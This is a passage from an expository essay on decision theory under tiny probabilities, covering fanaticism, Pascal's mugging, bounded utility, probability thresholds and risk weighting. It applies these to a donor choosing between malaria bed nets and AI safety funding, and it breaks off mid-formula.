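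Clatterbuck argues that it can be reasonable to treat a tiny probability as zero when the evidence is too coarse to tell the two apart. Clatterbuck compares such evidence to a ruler marked only in centimetres, which can show that a board is between 10 and 11 centimetres wide but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. The cut-off then depends on how fine the evidence is, which is less arbitrary than picking a number.

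A known chance is different, even if it is tiny. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people can build a billion missiles, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. If everyone rounds that chance down to zero, nobody builds a missile, although all of them together would have a 63% chance of deflecting the asteroid. Clatterbuck thinks people should build them even if the odds were uncertain, because wasting a missile is much less serious than failing to stop the asteroid. Rounding down is more reasonable when other tiny possibilities count against building the missiles, for example if terrorists might steal one and use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth.

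A $5,000 gift to AI safety is like building one missile. Its own effect is tiny, but many gifts together might remove a noticeable share of a risk that may be several per cent. Clatterbuck's argument applies better to the far-future scenarios. Most of the value in Tarsney's example depends on a one-in-a-million scenario, and the evidence is barely enough to distinguish that probability from one in a billion. The argument is also a reason not to count a small chance that a project prevents an AI catastrophe while ignoring a similar chance that it brings one closer.

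A maximiser of expected value would ask why we should choose zero if the plausible range runs from zero to one in 900 million. The midpoint is one in 1.8 billion, which is still a reason to act if enough lives are at stake. Clatterbuck answers that the evidence allows any number in the range, so practical reasons can decide which one to use. But Clatterbuck also notes that zero lies at the edge of nearly every such range. The argument might therefore permit a donor to ignore almost any small risk.

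## Should a tiny chance of an enormous benefit decide where money goes?

If a donor does not round tiny probabilities down to zero, a large enough benefit can outweigh anything. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) illustrates this with a donor who has $2,000. Spending it on bed nets would certainly prevent one death. The donor could instead fund research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the very distant future. There is a minute chance that the research will succeed only because of this gift and bring infinitely many happy lives into existence.

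If the prize is infinite, expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰ and the nets would save a billion people. Many people find this absurd. A large enough finite number of lives gives the same result.

*Fanaticism* is the view that, for any sure good and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is some good so enormous that a chance of it at that probability is better than the sure good. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no limit on how good an outcome can be has to accept this view. If bed nets would certainly save 1,000 people and the alternative has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, the alternative has the higher expected value whenever success would save more than a trillion lives.

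### The mugger

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the best-known example in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a dialogue of the same name. A mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay back more tomorrow. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will keep the promise is perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal replies that he thinks a payment that large is far less likely, because the mugger probably doesn't have the money.

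The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can produce any amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger would keep any promise however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it. The expected gain is:

1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal hands over the wallet.

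Pascal's earlier answer was better. If the chance of payment falls at least as fast as the promised amount grows, no promise is large enough to justify handing over the wallet. Pascal loses because he agrees to one fixed probability for promises of every size. But a mugger doesn't always need to claim magical powers. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a stranger in a pub asks one of Pascal's descendants for a pint of beer, and argues from plausible facts about humanity's long future and the tiny chance that everyday actions affect it.

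### The devil's tickets

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 99.9%, and then to swap that for one that gives 100 years with probability 99.8%. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the probability by a thousandth of its value.

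| Trades accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1 followed by 100 zeros | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | 37% |
| 10,000 | 1 followed by 10,000 zeros | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks good, yet someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that only three responses are possible. The dying person can accept every trade, which they call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. The person can refuse a trade at some point, however much the devil adds to the prize, which they call timidity. Or the person can hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. That means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is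 better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Beckstead and Thomas say little about the last option. The usual objection is that people who accept it could lose money by trading in circles. Someone who prefers each new ticket to the one before, but the first to the last, would pay a little for each trade and then pay again to get the first ticket back.

Every timid view conflicts with judgements that seem hard to give up, in some case like the following. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An improved raffle saves 10,000 if it succeeds, except that one success in a hundred goes wrong and saves only 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 in the one success in a hundred that goes wrong. After 1,000 changes of this kind, the raffle saves an unimaginable number of people, or nobody if it goes wrong, so the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10%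 to 9.9%. Each change looks like a clear improvement, but a timid donor may have to say that the final raffle is no better than the first.

Timidity also makes choices depend on things nobody can affect. Common ways of being timid are to ignore very small probabilities and to put a ceiling on value. If enough good things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the universe might already be close to the ceiling, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost nothing.

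Recklessness has problems of its own, and the best known comes from the St Petersburg gamble. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the gamble yields 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every actual outcome is finite. Someone who maximizes expected value and holds two separate tickets for this gamble would always swap the result of the first for the unplayed second, whatever the first had yielded, even though the tickets are identical. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless view, even one that doesn't use expected values, has to accept something like this or give up an even more basic principle.

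A reckless person would also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation that is almost sure infinite value is impossible but keeps spending nearly everything on research into it instead of building a very good society. The main reason to avoid smoking would then be that a longer life leaves more time for someone to discover a way to give you infinite value, and lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

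People who reject fanaticism may still end up with fanatical preferences. Suppose a donor gives fanatical theories a 1% chance of being right and handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility, weighting each theory by its probability. The donor's own preferences will then be fanatical, because unlimited value multiplied by 1% is still unlimited. Beckstead and Thomas accept that this could be a reason to handle moral uncertainty in some other way.

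### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Many philosophers reject fanaticism because of their intuitions about cases like the mugging. Wilkinson gives these intuitions little weight because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These mistakes are a reason to distrust people's judgment when they ignore a 1% risk, but they are weaker evidence against intuitions about odds of one in 10 quadrillion, which nobody has shown to be wrong.

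Wilkinson argues for fanaticism without assuming that expected value is the right rule. Suppose a donor would never give up 1,000 certain lives for a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number, however large. If the donor would give up one certain life for the same chance of saving some enormous number, then multiplying both numbers of lives by 1,000 reverses the donor's ranking, although every life counts the same. If the donor wouldn't give up even one life, or any smaller benefit, then somewhere between one in a million and certainty there must be two almost equal probabilities such that a trivial benefit at the higher one is at least as good as an astronomical benefit at the lower one.

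Wilkinson's Egyptology argument adapts an old objection to the view that we should maximise average happiness. That view implies that whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their lives count towards the average. Wilkinson argues that everyone who rejects fanaticism faces a similar problem. If adding the same amount of past good to every outcome changes a donor's ranking, the donor has to study Egypt before giving to charity. If it doesn't, the donor's uncertainty about Egypt can still matter.

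The second half of the argument relies on *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. A 50% chance of saving two people dominates a 50% chance of saving one, and very few people think choosing the dominated option is reasonable. Wilkinson shows that if a donor is unsure enough about how much good there was in ancient Egypt, and adds that good to both options, some long shots dominate a sure benefit that they didn't dominate before. The donor then has to choose a long shot over the sure benefit because of uncertainty about ancient Egypt.

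In Wilkinson's next case, the donor is uncertain how much good there was in the ancient Indus Valley civilisation. If archaeologists could settle this exactly, a donor who rejects fanaticism would decline the long shot whatever they found. Yet before they dig, the same donor has to accept it. Wilkinson thinks it is deeply irrational to make a choice that one knows one would reject after learning more, no matter what one learned.

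Russell (2021) replies in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that fanatics break the same rule. The example uses two separate St Petersburg gambles, the second of which pays one unit more than the first at every stage. The second dominates the first, so it is better. But whatever the second gamble pays will be finite, and a fanatic would prefer the unplayed first gamble to any finite amount. So the fanatic too prefers an option that would look no better than the alternative, whatever they learned about its result.

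Russell also tests the principle that what happens in distant galaxies should never affect a ranking, which Beckstead and Thomas had used against timidity. In his example, a lottery W creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives with the St Petersburg probabilities, and lotteries X and Y each create one life fewer at every stage. W is better than X and better than Y. If distant events never matter, W here and another W in a distant galaxy must together be better than X here and Y there. But X and Y can depend on one extra coin. If it lands heads, X gives one life and Y gives twice W's result minus one, and if it lands tails, they swap. X and Y then always add up to twice W's result, so together they cannot be worse than two W's.

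The principle is therefore false in general, unless something besides the number of happy lives matters. A weaker version, limited to gambles with finitely many outcomes, is consistent and supports fanaticism. Russell suspects that any reason anyone has to believe the weaker version is also a reason to believe the general one, but he doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. One of his examples of a real choice that raises the question is whether to divert money from preventing malaria to slightly lowering the risk of a catastrophe from AI.

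### How long a shot is one gift?

An AI catastrophe is not itself a long shot, since even the sceptical forecasters' estimate is about one in 260. The tiny number is the chance that one gift changes the outcome. Suppose that $1 billion lowers the risk by one basis point, which is within the range of published estimates. For the donor's $5,000, that means:

0.0001 × $5,000 ÷ $1 billion = 5 in 10 billion, or 1 in 2 billion

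5 in 10 billion × 8.3 billion people = about 4 lives

The same money spent on nets saves about one life, so AI safety has four times the expected value. But the AI safety gift has a 99.99999995% chance of changing nothing. Gifts to nets can also have no effect. If the number of deaths averted varies by chance around an average of one, about 37% of such gifts avert none.

The donor's odds are still five million times better than the odds Pascal gave the mugger. They are also based on more than ignorance, because the gift is part of a larger effort that might plausibly work.

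When people vote, they accept a tiny chance of affecting a large outcome. Suppose a voter has one chance in 10 million of deciding an election, and the better government would leave each of 60 million citizens $100 better off. The vote is then worth $600 to the country in expectation, which seems a good reason to spend an hour voting. The EA Forum entry *Pascal's mugging* argues that the case for reducing existential risk is not fundamentally different. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, adds that it is hard to find a view that rules out such work without also ruling out voting and wearing seat belts.

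The analogy only partly supports giving to AI safety. The donor's chance of making a difference is 200 times smaller than this voter's, and the donor gives up saving a child's life rather than an hour of time. Someone could reasonably accept long odds when giving up little but refuse them when giving up much more.

The odds also depend on whose money one counts. The table still assumes one basis point per $1 billion and ignores diminishing returns.

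| Unit | Money | Chance of preventing the catastrophe | Expected lives saved, AI safety | Lives saved with nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gift | $5,000 | 1 in 2 billion | 4 | 1 |
| One donor, giving $5,000 a year for 40 years | $200,000 | 1 in 50 million | 170 | 40 |
| One large funder | $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 830,000 | 200,000 |
| The whole field | $20 billion | 1 in 500 | 17 million | 4 million |

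The ratio of expected lives is the same in every row, so the unit makes no difference to someone who maximises expected value, but it matters a great deal to anyone who ignores small chances. As with the asteroid missiles, if 200,000 donors each ignored chances below one in a million, none of them would give $5,000 to AI safety, but a single funder with the same rule would give the same total of $1 billion.

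The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that gambles should be judged over an individual's life. Someone who takes many separate gambles will get close to their expected value in the long run, but a person lives only once and won't take enough gambles with tiny odds for any to pay off. Wilkinson answers that this may be right for choices about one's own life, but that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and if they all maximise expected value, enough of their long shots will pay off. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao similarly argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximise expected value every time if they considered the whole series of decisions that each choice belongs to.

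These arguments work best for gambles that succeed or fail separately, and gifts to AI safety mostly don't. If 200,000 donors each buy $5,000 worth of nets, they will save close to 200,000 people. If they all give to AI safety instead, together they will have one chance in 10,000 of preventing a single catastrophe. On these assumptions, even the whole field has a 99.8% chance of making no difference. Donors would get the benefit of averaging only if they spread their money over many unrelated long shots.

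So a single gift to AI safety is unlikely to make a difference, but giving it doesn't require fanaticism when the donor counts only people now alive. The benefit is limited to 8.3 billion lives, so the argument doesn't rely on ever larger benefits to make up for ever smaller odds. The far-future case can be very different. In one example, Tarsney gives space settlement and a lasting effect a combined chance of one in a million. Even if both happen, $1 million has only a two-in-100-trillion chance of making any difference. The overall chance is therefore 2 in 10²⁰, which is 5,000 times smaller than the chance Pascal gave the mugger.

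### What uncertainty about the rest of the world adds

A donor might want a rule that endorses ordinary long shots, such as voting, without obliging anyone to pay the mugger. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes stochastic dominance as that rule, and later returns to the subject in *Expected Value, to a Point*. The rule looks too weak at first, because neither saving one life for certain nor a one-in-2-billion chance of saving everyone dominates the other. Nets are more likely to save at least one person, while AI safety is more likely to save at least a thousand.

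Tarsney looks at the total good in the world after the choice, including the good that the choice can't affect. Nobody knows how much of that good there is. Tarsney calls this background uncertainty, and it can make the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominant.

The donor's $5,000 shows how this works. Pick any level of total good, and call it the target. Buying nets takes the world past the target only if the rest of the world falls short of it by less than one life. The gift to AI safety does so if the rest of the world falls short by anything up to 8.3 billion lives and the one-in-2-billion chance also comes off. Suppose the donor thinks there is a 50% chance that the background good is within 2 billion lives of some middle estimate, with the rest spread widely on both sides. For a target at the middle estimate, the chances of making the difference are:

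Nets: 1 in 6.3 billion

AI safety: 42% × 1 in 2 billion = 1 in 4.7 billion

AI safety is also more likely than nets to reach every other target, so it stochastically dominates nets. With half as much background uncertainty, neither option dominates, and the donor could choose either under Tarsney's rule.

The calculation uses a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve with much fatter tails. With an ordinary bell curve, AI safety never dominates, because extremely low levels of background good are so improbable that saving a life for certain always has the advantage at a low enough target.

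According to Wilkinson, the spread that is enough for a large enough prize equals the certain benefit divided by the long shot's probability. For a single gift, that is one life divided by one in 2 billion, or 2 billion lives. For the large funder, it is 200,000 lives divided by one in 10,000, which is also 2 billion. The answer is therefore the same for a single gift as for the whole field, which is an advantage over any rule with a fixed probability cut-off.

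Tarsney argues that donors should be this uncertain, because the total good in the universe depends on how many planets are inhabited, and our evidence about that is very poor. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney thinks background uncertainty settles many choices with odds of one in a billion or better, and probably many with much worse odds. The donor's odds of one in 2 billion are close to the first figure. At sufficiently extreme odds, the rule no longer requires people to take the long shot.

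Pascal may have to pay Bostrom's mugger. He risks only one happy day, so he would have to pay if his background uncertainty had a spread of 10 quadrillion happy days, or about 400 billion lives of seventy years. Someone who seriously wonders whether millions of other planets are inhabited could be that uncertain. If the mugger asked for something worth a whole life, the spread would have to be about 25,000 times larger. Background uncertainty therefore doesn't always protect people from muggers, especially those who ask for little.

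A donor can also reject the starting point of Tarsney's argument, which applies to people who judge a choice at least partly by the total good in the resulting world. Someone who cares only about the difference their own gift makes has no reason to add life on other planets to both sides of the comparison. Wilkinson considers Tarsney's proposed solution a drawback for people who reject fanaticism, because their choices come to depend on what they believe about distant places.

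Fat tails can also leave a distribution with no average, as in the Cauchy distribution. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the evidence supports such a distribution for the value of humanity's future. If so, its expected value is undefined, and a donor who relies on expected value alone can't say that any real option is better than another. Stochastic dominance can still rank some options.

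The rule doesn't always favour AI safety. If $1 billion lowers the risk by only 0.1 basis points, as in Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, the $5,000 gift to AI safety saves 0.4 lives in expectation. With enough background uncertainty, giving to nets then stochastically dominates giving to AI safety.

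## Can bounded utility or ignoring small probabilities avoid that result?

A donor who rejects fanaticism but wants to keep most of expected value reasoning can change how it treats either utility or probability. Bounded utility limits how much an enormous benefit counts. Probability discounting treats very small chances as zero.

### A ceiling on value

*Bounded utility* is a scale of value with a ceiling, so that ever larger outcomes add ever less. A simple version gives saving x lives the value:

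U(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k)

The maximum value is 1, and k determines how quickly the value approaches it. Saving k lives achieves 63% of the maximum, and saving 5k lives achieves more than 99%. When the number of lives saved is far below k, each life adds almost exactly 1/k.

Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁵. By expected lives saved, the gamble wins a thousandfold. With k = 10¹⁰, the values are:

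Sure option: 1,000 ÷ 10¹⁰ = 10⁻⁷

Gamble: 10⁻⁹ × 1 = 10⁻⁹

The sure option is now a hundred times better. With k = 10¹³, the sure option's value falls to 10⁻¹⁰ while the gamble's stays at 10⁻⁹, so the gamble is ten times better. A larger prize would not change either result, because 10¹⁵ lives already reach the ceiling. In effect, no prize counts for more than k times as much as saving one person, and the gamble is better whenever k is above 10¹².

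No fact about malaria or AI determines k, but a donor could work backwards from judgements about cases. Someone who would never give up 1,000 certain lives for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number needs a k of at most 10¹². If the same person would give them up for a one-in-a-million chance of saving enough people, k has to be above 10⁹, which leaves a thousandfold range. Because a k chosen this way is derived from the donor's judgements, the donor can't use it to justify them.

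A low ceiling has a serious cost. Suppose a disaster threatens all 8.3 billion people alive, and k is 1 billion. The donor can save 4 billion people, chosen by lot, or take a 98% chance of saving everyone:

4 billion for certain: 1 − e^(−4) = 0.982

98% chance of 8.3 billion: 0.98 × (1 − e^(−8.3)) = 0.980

The donor picks the option in which 4.3 billion people die. Yet each person has a 48% chance of surviving under that option and a 98% chance under the other, so everyone alive would prefer the other. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022), a doctoral thesis in philosophy, shows more generally that someone who adds up well-being across people and then caps the total will sometimes have to choose an option that is better for nobody and worse for some.

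Kosonen points out in *Tiny probabilities of great value* that a high ceiling on utility may not help much either. With k = 10²⁰, a donor would let 1,000 people die for a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of saving enough others, the same odds that Pascal gave the mugger.

Still, the case for a ceiling on utility doesn't rest only on avoiding Pascal's mugging, because the standard axioms behind expected utility theory require one. Bounded utility is therefore the orthodox view in decision theory. The objections come mainly from ethics, where it seems odd that a person's life should matter less because many other people are doing well.

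### The donor's good or the world's

So far x has been the number of lives the donor saves. Many people think we should care about how well the world goes, regardless of who makes it better, and they would bound the world's total value instead. That total includes lives on distant planets and lives that ended long ago, so the donor's choice can again depend on what happened in ancient Egypt.

Another bounded curve is U(x) = x/(x + k), with k = 10¹⁰. For the same two options, the sure one is again worth a hundred times as much as the gamble if the world contains no other good. If 10¹³ good lives have already been lived elsewhere, the gamble is worth about ten times as much as the sure option. That background lowers the value of the 1,000 lives by a factor of a million but lowers the gamble's value by a factor of only about a thousand.

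Most bounded curves have this problem, but the exponential one doesn't. If the rest of the world contains an amount of good B, the total value is:

1 − e^(−(B + x)/k) = 1 − e^(−B/k) × e^(−x/k)

The background only multiplies the last term. If B is uncertain but independent of what happens to the gift, the donor can average the two factors separately, and every option gets the same multiplier. Learning more about the Egyptians would scale all the differences between options by the same factor, so it could not reverse their ranking.

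This works only if the background is independent. Kosonen describes a choice between two projects whose success depends on how good humanity's past was. The first saves a billion people, but only if the past contained an extra 100 billion good lives, which is 90% likely. The second saves a million people, but only if the past did not contain those lives. With k = 10¹⁰, the exponential curve makes the second project about two and a half times as good, even though it is far less likely to work and would save far fewer people. Few real gifts depend on the distant past in this way.

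The background also can't be too uncertain. Under the Cauchy distribution, which let AI safety stochastically dominate nets, the average of e^(−B/k) is infinite, so every option gets a value of minus infinity and the formula can't rank them. The exponential curve therefore avoids Tarsney's and Wilkinson's results about background uncertainty only for a donor who thinks extremely bad backgrounds are extremely unlikely.

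The larger defect is that the exponential curve caps the value of gains but not the badness of losses, which grows at an increasing rate. With k = 10¹⁰, losing a trillion lives has a value of about −e^100, or roughly −3 × 10⁴³. A one in 10⁴⁰ chance of such a loss outweighs any benefit, even a certain one. This donor would therefore refuse a mugger who promises happy days but hand over the wallet to one who threatens a catastrophe.

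Adding a floor brings back the dependence on the background, because only linear and exponential utility functions avoid it, and none of them has both a ceiling and a floor. A floor also has strange results. Kosonen imagines a coin toss that creates many unhappy lives on heads and gives one person a lollipop on tails. An alternative toss creates far more unhappy lives on heads and gives two people lollipops on tails. Near the floor, the additional unhappy lives hardly count, so the second lollipop can make the alternative better.

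### Nets and AI safety under a ceiling

The table applies the exponential curve to the donor's $5,000 gift, with the ceiling applied to the good the donor does. As before, the gift has a one-in-2-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. Each figure is the number of lives saved with certainty that would be worth as much as the gift to AI safety. The same gift to nets saves about one life.

| Ceiling | Only people alive today | 100 trillion future people |
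|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 50,000 |
| k = 10¹³ | 4 | 5,000 |
| k = 10¹⁰ | 2.8 | 5 |
| k = 10⁹ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ceiling greatly weakens the case based on the far future. With k = 10¹⁰, counting a million years of future people less than doubles the value of AI safety, whereas without a ceiling it multiplies that value by 12,000. The case based on people now alive barely changes until k falls to roughly the world's population. Nets are the better choice only when k is below about 2 billion, and a donor with a k that low values saving all 8.3 billion people less than 2 billion times as much as saving one.

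Because the curve has no floor, the chance that the work backfires matters more. In the earlier example, a funder had a 40% chance of lowering the risk, and the spending did more harm than good only if the chance of raising it by the same amount was above 40%. With k = 10¹⁰ and the ceiling applied to the funder's own good, that threshold falls to 17%.

By contrast, putting the ceiling on the world's total value can favour AI safety. A life adds more value in a world that has just lost 8.3 billion people than in one that hasn't, and preventing the catastrophe avoids that loss. With k = 10¹⁰, a 5% risk and only present people counted, the gift to AI safety is worth about six certain lives instead of four. The threshold for backfiring also stays at 40%, since causing a catastrophe and preventing one involve the same two outcomes.

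Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, explains why a ceiling on utility makes so little difference here. Philosophers usually test these theories on a choice between a sure good and a tiny chance of an enormous one. In the donor's case, humanity already has a middling chance of surviving, and the gift raises that chance very slightly. Survival and extinction are both likely enough to matter whatever the donor does, so a ceiling high enough to distinguish between them leaves the donor with much the same trade-off as before. People who find it fanatical to give up a certain benefit for a one-in-2-billion increase in the chance of survival will often find that bounded utility still recommends it.

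### Setting small probabilities to zero

The other repair is to ignore very small probabilities, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century for the St Petersburg gamble. Its best-known recent defender is Bradley Monton, who argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that someone who maximises expected utility could needlessly end up poor and close to death by accepting gambles like the mugger's. He recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake, and maximising expected utility over what remains. The philosopher Nicholas Smith takes the milder view that people may ignore such probabilities but don't have to.

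The answer then depends on which probabilities count as "very small", and the proposed thresholds differ by a factor of more than 100 billion. The last column of the table shows how large a gift to AI safety must be for its chance of preventing the catastrophe to reach each threshold, assuming each $1 billion reduces the risk by one basis point.

| Proposed by | Threshold | Reason | Smallest gift that counts |
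|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day | $1 billion |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day | $69 million |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row | Half a cent |

Under Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold, the donor with $5,000 should buy nets. Monton's threshold excludes Pascal's mugger and Tarsney's far-future example, but does not change the donor's choice.

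Monton accepts that there is no single correct threshold and thinks that people may choose their own within reason. Kosonen argues that no threshold rules out all the objectionable choices and nothing else. Someone who uses Monton's threshold would still give up any number of certain lives for a one-in-2-quadrillion chance of saving enough others, which seems no more sensible than doing so at slightly worse odds. A vague threshold softens this objection but doesn't remove it. Clatterbuck suggests that the threshold should depend on how fine-grained the evidence is, which at least gives a reason for choosing one threshold over another.

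A donor who ignores small probabilities also has to decide how finely to divide the outcomes. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at one in 30 over the next century. A century has about 877,000 hours, so the chance that the catastrophe happens in any particular hour is about one in 26 million. A donor with Condorcet's threshold who looked at each hour separately would ignore every one of them, and so ignore the whole risk. One solution is to treat equally good outcomes as the same, but an extinction that comes an hour later is probably slightly less bad, so it would still count as a different outcome.

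The simplest rule, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, also leads to choices that are plainly wrong. If a lottery ticket has a tiny chance of winning $1 million, the rule makes it exactly as good as no ticket. Using tiny probabilities to break ties fixes that case but not others. Suppose the threshold is 3%, and compare two options with these payments:

| Probability | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
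| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

The chance of winning $100 is below 3% for both A and B, so the donor ignores it and rescales the other probabilities. A is then worth 0.50 ÷ 0.99 × $10 = $5.05, and B is worth 0.49 ÷ 0.98 × $10 = $5.00. The donor therefore chooses A, even though B pays at least as much in every case and sometimes more.

Monton would add a separate rule against choosing an option like A. He also replies that orthodox theory has a similar flaw, because it gives no value to improvements with a probability of exactly zero, such as a prize for hitting one exact point on a dartboard. That reply has some merit, but improvements with a 1% chance are much more common in ordinary life than improvements with a chance of zero.

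*Tail discounting* avoids both problems. The donor ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small probability at each end. Cutting the outcomes into hours doesn't change the ranking, so it makes no difference. But like the other versions, tail discounting can lead people to pay for something they could have had for free. Kosonen gives an example with two lottery tickets, originally aimed at the view that we should ignore whatever we know won't happen. Suppose the threshold is one in a million. Ticket B has a one in 10,000 chance of paying a modest prize, for guessing at least five numbers. Ticket A has a one in 10 million chance of paying an enormous prize, for guessing all seven. The holder of B prefers it to A, because A's chance of winning is below the threshold. But if five numbers come up, the chance of having all seven rises to one in 1,000, and the holder would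 swap B for A. Knowing this in advance, the holder would pay someone not to offer the swap.

Anyone who accepts fanaticism is open to similar traps with St Petersburg gambles, so this objection doesn't settle the matter in favour of expected value. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (Cibinel, 2023) adds that any precise version of the rule to ignore small probabilities leads either to verdicts much like the fanatical ones or to circular preferences.

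### Small chances that add up

Ignoring small chances is most dangerous when many people do it, or when one person does it many times. In Kosonen's example, someone fires a gun into the air at a celebration. If the bullet has one chance in 20,000 of hitting each of the 10,000 people in the crowd, it has an even chance of hitting somebody. Under Buffon's threshold, each person's risk counts as zero, and each person enjoys the moment, so the shot counts as better for each of them considered separately.

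The same reasoning would exclude some proven health programmes. Vitamin A supplements cost $1 to $2 per child per year, and GiveWell expected them to save one life in Côte d'Ivoire for every $17,271 spent. A year's supplements therefore have between about a one in 17,000 and a one in 9,000 chance of saving a particular child there. A donor who used Buffon's threshold and considered each child separately would ignore that chance across most of this range.

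Monton and Smith reply that a person should judge similar choices together and should not ignore small chances if their combined probability is above the threshold. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives the example of seat belts. Wearing one on a single trip prevents only a tiny risk, but the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about one in 100, so always wearing one makes sense. The reply works well for seat belts and vitamin A. According to Kosonen, it doesn't help with the two lottery tickets. It also covers only the choices of one person.

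### Does ignoring small chances favour nets?

Kosonen examines three ways that ignoring small probabilities might count against work on existential risk. In the thesis, a donor can use $10,000 either to save about 2.5 lives with bed nets or to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in 10 billion. The AI figure follows from Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate.

Even Greaves and MacAskill's risk of one in 1,000 is too high for the donor to ignore the catastrophe itself, since it is ten times Buffon's threshold, the highest of the three. Tail discounting would still count extinction even if it were very unlikely, as long as there are appreciable chances of both better and worse outcomes. Extinction then lies in the middle of the ranking, where the donor counts every shift in probability in full.

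Alternatively, the donor might ignore improbable futures such as space settlement, which account for most of the people in the largest estimates. On Kosonen's figures, the gift to AI safety still does more good than nets if at least 25 billion people can be expected to live after the next hundred years. With a steady population of 11 billion, that requires the risk of extinction to stay below about 0.38% a year. Ord's estimate of one in six for all existential risks this century is equivalent to 0.18% a year. A donor who ignores improbable futures can therefore still prefer AI safety. On the same cautious estimate, however, nets do more good if only people alive today count.

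In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls the remaining argument the strongest of the three. It applies the threshold to the probability that the donor makes a difference. The catastrophe may happen regardless of the gift, be avoided regardless of the gift, or depend on the gift. The last case has a probability of one in 10 billion. A donor who treats that probability as zero sees no benefit in giving to AI safety and buys nets.

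This version of discounting favours nets most clearly, but Kosonen has two objections to it. First, the three-way division is arbitrary, and a more principled division, by how good the outcomes are, leads to the same kind of mistake as choosing option A above. Second, if everyone ignores a chance this small, nobody acts, as Clatterbuck's asteroid missiles illustrate.

The obvious remedy is to ask whether everyone working on the problem collectively has a good enough chance of making a difference. Kosonen argues that this remedy would also stop AI safety from being discounted, because $1 billion lowers the risk by at least one in 100,000 even on the cautious estimate, and that if the remedy fails, discounting is too implausible to be a reason for choosing nets. This argument is strong against the thresholds of Condorcet and Monton, but one in 100,000 is still below Buffon's, which would take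 $10 billion to reach on the cautious estimate.

The remedy also has drawbacks. The donor has to decide whose choices to include, and what one donor should do depends on how many others face the same choice, even if they are far away and have no contact with the donor. A defender of discounting might accept that AI safety passes the test and still value the rule for excluding other long shots.

The chances also have to add up across people. If a million people pay Pascal's mugger, their combined chance of a reward is no better than one person's, because the mugger either has magical powers or doesn't. The chances from AI safety donations mostly do add up, because more researchers can try more approaches. But some projects depend on a single improbable assumption, for example that an unproven theory of how future AI systems will work is correct. Extra donors can't make the assumption more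 likely to be true, so a donor who ignores small probabilities can reasonably apply the threshold to the assumption itself.

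## What do risk aversion and ambiguity aversion recommend?

Risk aversion can change how much weight each possible outcome gets without changing its value or probability. In the best-developed version of this idea, the weight depends on the outcome's probability and on where it ranks from worst to best among the possible outcomes. By contrast, a ceiling on value changes what an outcome is worth, and a probability threshold excludes some chances altogether.

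### Giving worse outcomes more weight

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, applies this version, called *risk-weighted expected utility*, to donors. For a gift with two possible outcomes, the formula is:

value = low outcome + r(p) × (high outcome − low outcome)

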